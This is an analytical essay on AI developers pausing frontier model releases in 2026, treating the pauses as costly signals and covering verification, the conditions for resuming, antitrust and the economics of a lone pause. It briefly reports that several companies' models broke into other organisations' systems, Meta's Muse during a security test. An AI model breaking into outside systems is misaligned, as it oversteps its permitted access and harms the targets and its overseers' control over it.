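WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of his essay, more than double that morning's rise. By contrast, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets had dipped in September when four American AI companies endorsed a possible pause. Investors may dislike an industry-wide slowdown because it threatens growth everywhere, but see one company's delay as a sign of good management. Two days of trading are far too little to establish this, particularly since index funds were forced to buy on the second.

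Amodei's main audience may have been AI safety critics rather than investors. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the delay came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so in November it had some reason to show that it could still do it. If that was the motive, the delay was a signal in the ordinary sense, and its value depends on whether a careless company would have given up as much to win those critics back.

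### Did the Hugging Face attack provide cover?

In the blending-in model, firms with weak projects stop when a public shock gives them an excuse. The timing of the pauses fits this model, since five of the nine in the table came in the three months that began with the Hugging Face attack, not counting the large run that OpenAI was already holding back by mid-August. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). But some of the internet users Liu quoted suspected that "paused for safety" would become the standard explanation for training runs that had gone badly.

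A general lack of progress is unlikely, given what the companies did next. OpenAI released Astra soon after its August pause and GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Exame reports that a mathematician used a research version of Claude to help produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It also reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof. Anthropic's research clearly had not stalled. Still, a company that is doing well overall can have one disappointing model. OpenAI might have found it easier to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra if it was only slightly better than the model already on sale.

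Comparing developers that had incidents with similar ones that didn't would help show how much the shock contributed, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Google's Gemini did so in May, and KTVU reports that the company disclosed this in September, after a newspaper asked about it. Google may have carried on after its incident, or it may have paused without saying so, as Anthropic did in August.

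Meta's announcement that it was delaying its Muse model reveals little by itself about the company's motives. By early August, Muse had hacked another company during a security test. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns and implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. Meta may have been cautious, wanted to avoid a second incident, or wanted to show that companies could manage the risks without new rules. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know the original release date, the test results, and whether customers were waiting for the model.

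### Why critics distrusted the companies

By September, few people took the companies' motives on trust. Olson attributed much of this doubt to money, because Anthropic's leaders warned that AI might destroy humanity while preparing for what many expected to be the largest share sale in history. Critics also doubted the people who might check the companies' claims. Many safety organizations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff or accept free use of the companies' models, and sceptics pointed to personal and financial ties between Anthropic and METR. Some businesses also objected because they relied on cheaper open models that new restrictions might ban.

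David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead in place. Their objection to an industry-wide agreement is serious, but it doesn't explain why companies paused alone, since doing so put their own leads at risk.

A developer that pauses alone could still gain later if its pause helped bring about an agreement. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cited its pause while proposing common safety standards, which it said would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Amodei likewise described Anthropic's delay in an essay that called for legislation. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei's September proposals were surely sincere but would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. If a company expects favourable rules to make up for what it loses by pausing, the pause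 is a smaller sacrifice and weaker evidence that the company cares about anyone else.

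## What would make a pause more believable, and at what cost?

A developer can make a pause more convincing by extending it, but every extra week costs it money and lets rivals gain ground. It could instead give outsiders better evidence of why it stopped, how far its project had come, whether it has really stopped and what would allow it to resume. Each kind of evidence removes a different doubt, but most have drawbacks.

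### Evidence of danger

Suppose a developer stops training and says only that its safety methods are not yet good enough. The rival in the earlier example put the chance of danger at 20% and would stop only if that estimate rose above 37.5%. A pause with so little explanation probably won't raise the estimate that far.

Some participants in online debates about AI safety argue that a developer who paused without giving reasons would persuade nobody. They think a pause makes the world safer mainly by convincing other developers that there is something to fear, which a show of moral seriousness can't do. They point to Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within a week of his dismissal in November 2023. The board had said he was not consistently candid but did not publish its evidence.

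The argument is strong when the audience has to decide what to do about other companies' systems. It is weaker when a regulator wants to know how careful one company is, because even a careless firm would hesitate to release a model it had publicly shown to be dangerous.

### Why rivals might doubt a warning

Rivals may also suspect a developer of exaggerating a danger to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that labs can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe.

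Suppose a lab runs 20 independent tests on a model. A dangerous model fails each test with probability 30%, and a harmless one with probability 5%. If the lab picks one test at random and reports a failure, a rival that initially thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous should now be 86% sure that it is. If the lab reports only its worst result, a failure is much weaker evidence, because even a harmless model has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The rival should be only 61% sure. The lab would be more persuasive if it published all 20 results, since a dangerous model would fail about six tests and a harmless one about one.

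The paper also concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. One likely reason is that a lab gains less from exaggerating if its rivals will soon find out. If a lab gained 20 from an exaggerated warning and lost 50 if rivals exposed the exaggeration, it would exaggerate unless the chance of exposure was at least 40%.

A developer that is far ahead will probably encounter new dangers first, when its rivals have no comparable model on which to repeat its tests. By the time they have one, they may be close to causing the same harm. An outside evaluator with access to the leader's model could confirm the leader's warning sooner.

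Even a warning that rivals believe may not stop them, because the labs in this model set their thresholds for action too high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about limited disasters. In its winner-takes-all race, developers may learn from such a disaster that AI is more dangerous than they thought, but they still face almost the same pressure to deploy first. They may even speed up if each thinks it is more likely than its rival to succeed safely. A disaster slows the race only if it leads to measures that change the developers' incentives, such as legal liability. Evidence of danger may therefore achieve more with governments, which can impose such measures, than with rivals.

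### Evidence that could help rivals

A developer that proves its model is dangerous may also help others build or misuse a similar one. Rivals would learn that a capability is possible, and a detailed account of the tests might show criminals how to use it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants favoured sharing general findings widely and details only with trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on the recipient's security clearance or legal role. Participants also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have a remedy, since they may otherwise have strong reasons to keep quiet. This protection would make disclosure a smaller sacrifice, and so weaker evidence of concern, but outsiders would probably hear about more dangers.

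If a developer shows its evidence only to an evaluator, the public has to trust the evaluator. An evaluator that endorsed every pause would add no credibility. An endorsement would mean more from an evaluator that had sometimes said publicly that a company's evidence was weak.

### Evidence of progress

An evaluator inside the company could also report whether the project was going well when it stopped. In the four-type example, outsiders who knew a paused project was ahead could be 89% sure its developer was careful, compared with 65% without knowing its progress. The evaluator would have to see the models the company uses in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers can earn more trust by disclosing how they use such models and what safeguards they apply than by saying nothing.

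A developer that paused a thriving project would want an evaluator to confirm that the project was going well. If evaluators were available to every company, a company that refused an evaluation would look as if its project had stalled. To avoid helping rivals, the evaluator could publish only one sentence saying, for instance, that the company's best internal model outperformed every model on the market.

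Outsiders would also like to know whether a danger is limited to one company. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a warning system, modelled partly on bank supervision, in which labs publish their computing use, safety results and incident counts. The system would issue an alert if, for example, the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two or more labs, or several labs crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. If a developer paused after such an alert, outsiders would have less reason to suspect it was hiding commercial trouble. But the alert would also give any stalled developer an excuse to stop, as a public accident does.

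### Checking that work has stopped

When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June 2026, it wanted labs to be able to verify that rivals had stopped, so that nobody could secretly advance during a slowdown (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Inspectors could count chips and audit data centres to look for large training runs. However, Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that progress also depends on algorithms and data, so a durable halt would have to cover these too. He lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and others may be undesirable.

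The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that states and companies would not want to expose their technology to inspection and would have strong incentives to cheat. It adds that even if inspectors caught a powerful government cheating, compliant governments could not force it to stop. In this view, an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

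*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a partial answer with a model of two countries that agree to pause. If one catches the other advancing in secret, it resumes development. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both stay paused, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the other country catches it and the race restarts. Inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to remove the incentive to cheat, because that lowers the expected payoff from cheating to 2.5.

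The threat to resume deters cheating only if a country would carry it out. If racing is dangerous enough, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused, and then no amount of monitoring will deter the other country from cheating. In a more dangerous version of the scenario, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

Agreements also become harder to enforce the longer they last. Computing power accumulates during the pause, so a secret project can catch up faster if it starts later. A follower that begins six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader if it cheats at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. Inspectors therefore have less time to catch it. In the example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much,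 the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

### Conditions for resuming

If OpenAI had published in advance the tests its systems had to pass before it restarted its largest training run in August 2026, outsiders could have checked the restart against them.

Stating the conditions for ending a pause could also expose some pauses made for show. A developer that has found a specific danger can name the test that its model failed and must later pass, while one that paused for show would have to invent a problem or leave the condition vague.

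*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for a similarly vague promise to "pause development when necessary," which didn't specify what would trigger a pause. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause also requires specifying what lifts it and who adjudicates (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

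The most detailed answer to these questions is in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They suggest setting a higher standard for resuming than for stopping, with more varied and demanding tests, so that a developer couldn't resume after a small change that barely brought its model below the danger threshold. They also warn that developers may train their models to pass known tests, and recommend keeping some test material private. A company should therefore probably publish what its model must be unable to do, but let an evaluator choose the exact questions.

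### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research. Other developers hear of the failure and take the same steps. They all resume only after someone has investigated the danger and the models have met a safety standard.

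The scheme has four versions. The last column of the table applies the signalling argument to each.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | What outsiders can infer from a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | Each developer | The developer had some reason to stop |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | Someone's model failed, and the developer preferred stopping to paying a penalty |
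| Mutual auditor | An auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor | An independent tester found a danger |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | A danger met the legal threshold |

Under an agreement or a mutual auditor, a developer shows concern mainly by joining, because its later pauses are required by contract. Even joining is an ambiguous sign of concern, though. Alaga and Schuett worry that leading developers might dishonestly trigger pauses to hold back their rivals, and that if each company had its own auditor, lagging companies might do the same to catch up. They suggest transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since a false alarm would probably require several teams to cooperate.

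They consider voluntary pausing the most feasible but least desirable version. They see a mutual auditor as a promising compromise, but think the law should eventually require developers to test their models and pause. They also worry that if developers pause over dangers the public finds unconvincing, people may take later warnings less seriously. This is a reason to set a high threshold for pausing, although a high threshold will miss some real dangers.

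### A pause that the law requires

Outsiders would learn nothing about a developer's concern from a pause that the law imposed on everyone. Developers could still signal concern by pausing for longer than the law required. In the two-type model, a careful developer needed to pause for four weeks to stand out. If everyone had to stop for six weeks, it would need to pause for four more, because careless firms would lose money during the compulsory weeks whatever they did next. But if the law made regulators rely less on trust, so that trust was worth half as much, two extra weeks would be enough.

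A compulsory pause could still reduce risk, because it would also stop developers that would never stop voluntarily. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a common rule with restraint by a single lab. In an illustrative model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through the "takeoff period", when AI increasingly speeds up its own development. A common rule limiting the share of computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months. Restraint by one lab does not slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. The rule slows research without stopping it, but the same reasoning should apply to a pause.

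A regulator that can stop every developer has less need to know which ones would stop voluntarily. If the law requires independent tests, outsiders can learn about dangers from the results without having to infer them from a developer's decision to pause.

Alaga and Schuett nevertheless expect difficulties with a legal requirement. Legislation takes time, developers may lobby to weaken it, and regulators may be reluctant to enforce it. A badly designed rule could also let developers keep improving their algorithms on small models during the pause, and their capabilities could then jump when it ended.

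Developers would also resume with more computing power than they had when they stopped, but this isn't always harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a pause in which researchers learn nothing about safety. If the pause begins early, the developer later moves through the most dangerous stages faster and so spends less time exposed to their risks. Pausing after about month 13 raises the overall risk, because the developer spends the pause with a more dangerous model. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that the risk of advancing is proportional to speed. If rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up quickly could make even an early pause harmful.

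### The antitrust problem

Companies may be unable to agree on a pause without breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

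The legal risk varies among the four versions of coordinated pausing. It is low for a company that stops on its own and high for companies that sign a pausing agreement. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The measures that make a joint pause believable, such as verification and penalties for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Lone pauses therefore carry the least legal risk, but Felstead thinks they would accomplish little.

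Safety might not be an acceptable defence to an antitrust claim. An American engineering society argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that courts might treat AI more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

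If Congress required developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that Congress will do this soon, so he suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission meanwhile explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. Alaga and Schuett note that EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. They suggest that developers make independent commitments and communicate through an auditor or a regulator.

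### How long can a leader afford to pause?

A pause can distinguish careful developers from careless ones only if the careless ones keep working. Suppose the careful developer in the two-type model starts six weeks ahead of a careless rival that works at the same speed. When trust is worth 20, it can distinguish itself with a four-week pause and remain two weeks ahead. When trust is worth 50, it has to pause for ten weeks and ends up four weeks behind. The careless developer then has the most advanced system, and regulators know that it is careless.

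Better evidence would reduce this danger. If evaluators had an even chance of exposing a careless firm that copied the pause, copying would be worth only 25 to that firm. A five-week pause would then be enough, and the careful developer would stay one week ahead.

Gan's model of two countries shows why a follower may need longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn as it gets closer. If its own research speed is constant, it catches up after

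$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months, where G is the initial gap in capability, a is the follower's own research speed and δ is the rate at which it closes the gap by learning from the leader. In the main example, where research also accelerates, the follower starts six months behind and learning accounts for 81% of its initial progress. It needs 12 months to catch up.

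But the 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated how much the follower must be learning from the leader. If the follower relied only on its own research, it would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Neither time exceeds the six-month lead, because computing power keeps growing and the follower can therefore do the same research faster than the leader did.

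Leading AI companies are probably more alike than the two countries in the main example, so the shorter times seem a better guide to how long a company could pause. By the paper's formula, a company would need to start about six and a half weeks ahead of an equally equipped rival to stop for six weeks without losing its lead. Few outsiders know whether any company is that far ahead.

The effect of a pause also depends on how the leader uses its computing power. In the main example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader reduces it to 29% if the leader shifts the computing power it had devoted to advancing AI to safety research, but only to 71% if it uses all its computing power to serve customers. A commercial developer would be tempted to serve customers, and outsiders who saw only that training had stopped would not know which it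 was doing.

The reduction to 29% also depends on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced stage ends the danger from the other. If the follower's project remains dangerous until it too reaches that stage, the leader's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

A company that falls behind during a pause can catch up. In the same example, a leader that pauses for 36 months loses its lead but still reaches the most advanced stage first, because its research is much faster when it resumes. A company that lost customers and investors during the pause might not recover so easily.

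### The case for pausing alone

Some people who want Anthropic to pause alone have proposed a version meant to limit the damage. The company would stop advancing its models for about three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, publish its reasons and ask its rivals to join. Supporters think weaker developers could not catch up much in that time, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face great pressure to follow. As evidence that governments respond to restraint, they note that Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

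Supporters also doubt that Anthropic's lead is worth protecting. They argue that if advanced AI is easy to make safe, any leader will do it, because none wants to lose control of its own systems. If it is extremely hard, Anthropic will fail too. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where only a careful leader would succeed and Anthropic's falling behind would do the most harm.

Sceptics reply that Anthropic could make such a gesture only once and that a global pause would be unlikely to follow. Customers might admire a company for refusing a government's demands, but would have less reason to stay if its models stopped improving. Without their money, the company might be unable to afford the computing power for safety research.

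Other critics would accept a lone pause if Anthropic first tried every available fix, then asked METR and the UK's AI Security Institute to check its evidence. Next, it would show rivals that the problem probably affected their models too, and offer governments a draft policy. This plan deals with the lack of stated reasons and the suspicions of exaggeration, but it would take time, and the dangerous model would still exist while Anthropic carried it out.

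Felstead notes that no lab paused after an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month halt to training. But this is only a limited guide to what would happen if a leading developer stopped first, because that developer would be giving something up, while most of the signatories had nothing to lose by signing.

One participant in the debate suggested a way for companies to avoid taking that risk alone. Chief executives could privately tell a matching system that they were worried enough to discuss a pause, and it would put them in touch only if at least two had done so. This would keep a company's worry hidden from rivals that didn't share it, although its antitrust lawyers might object to the resulting conversation.
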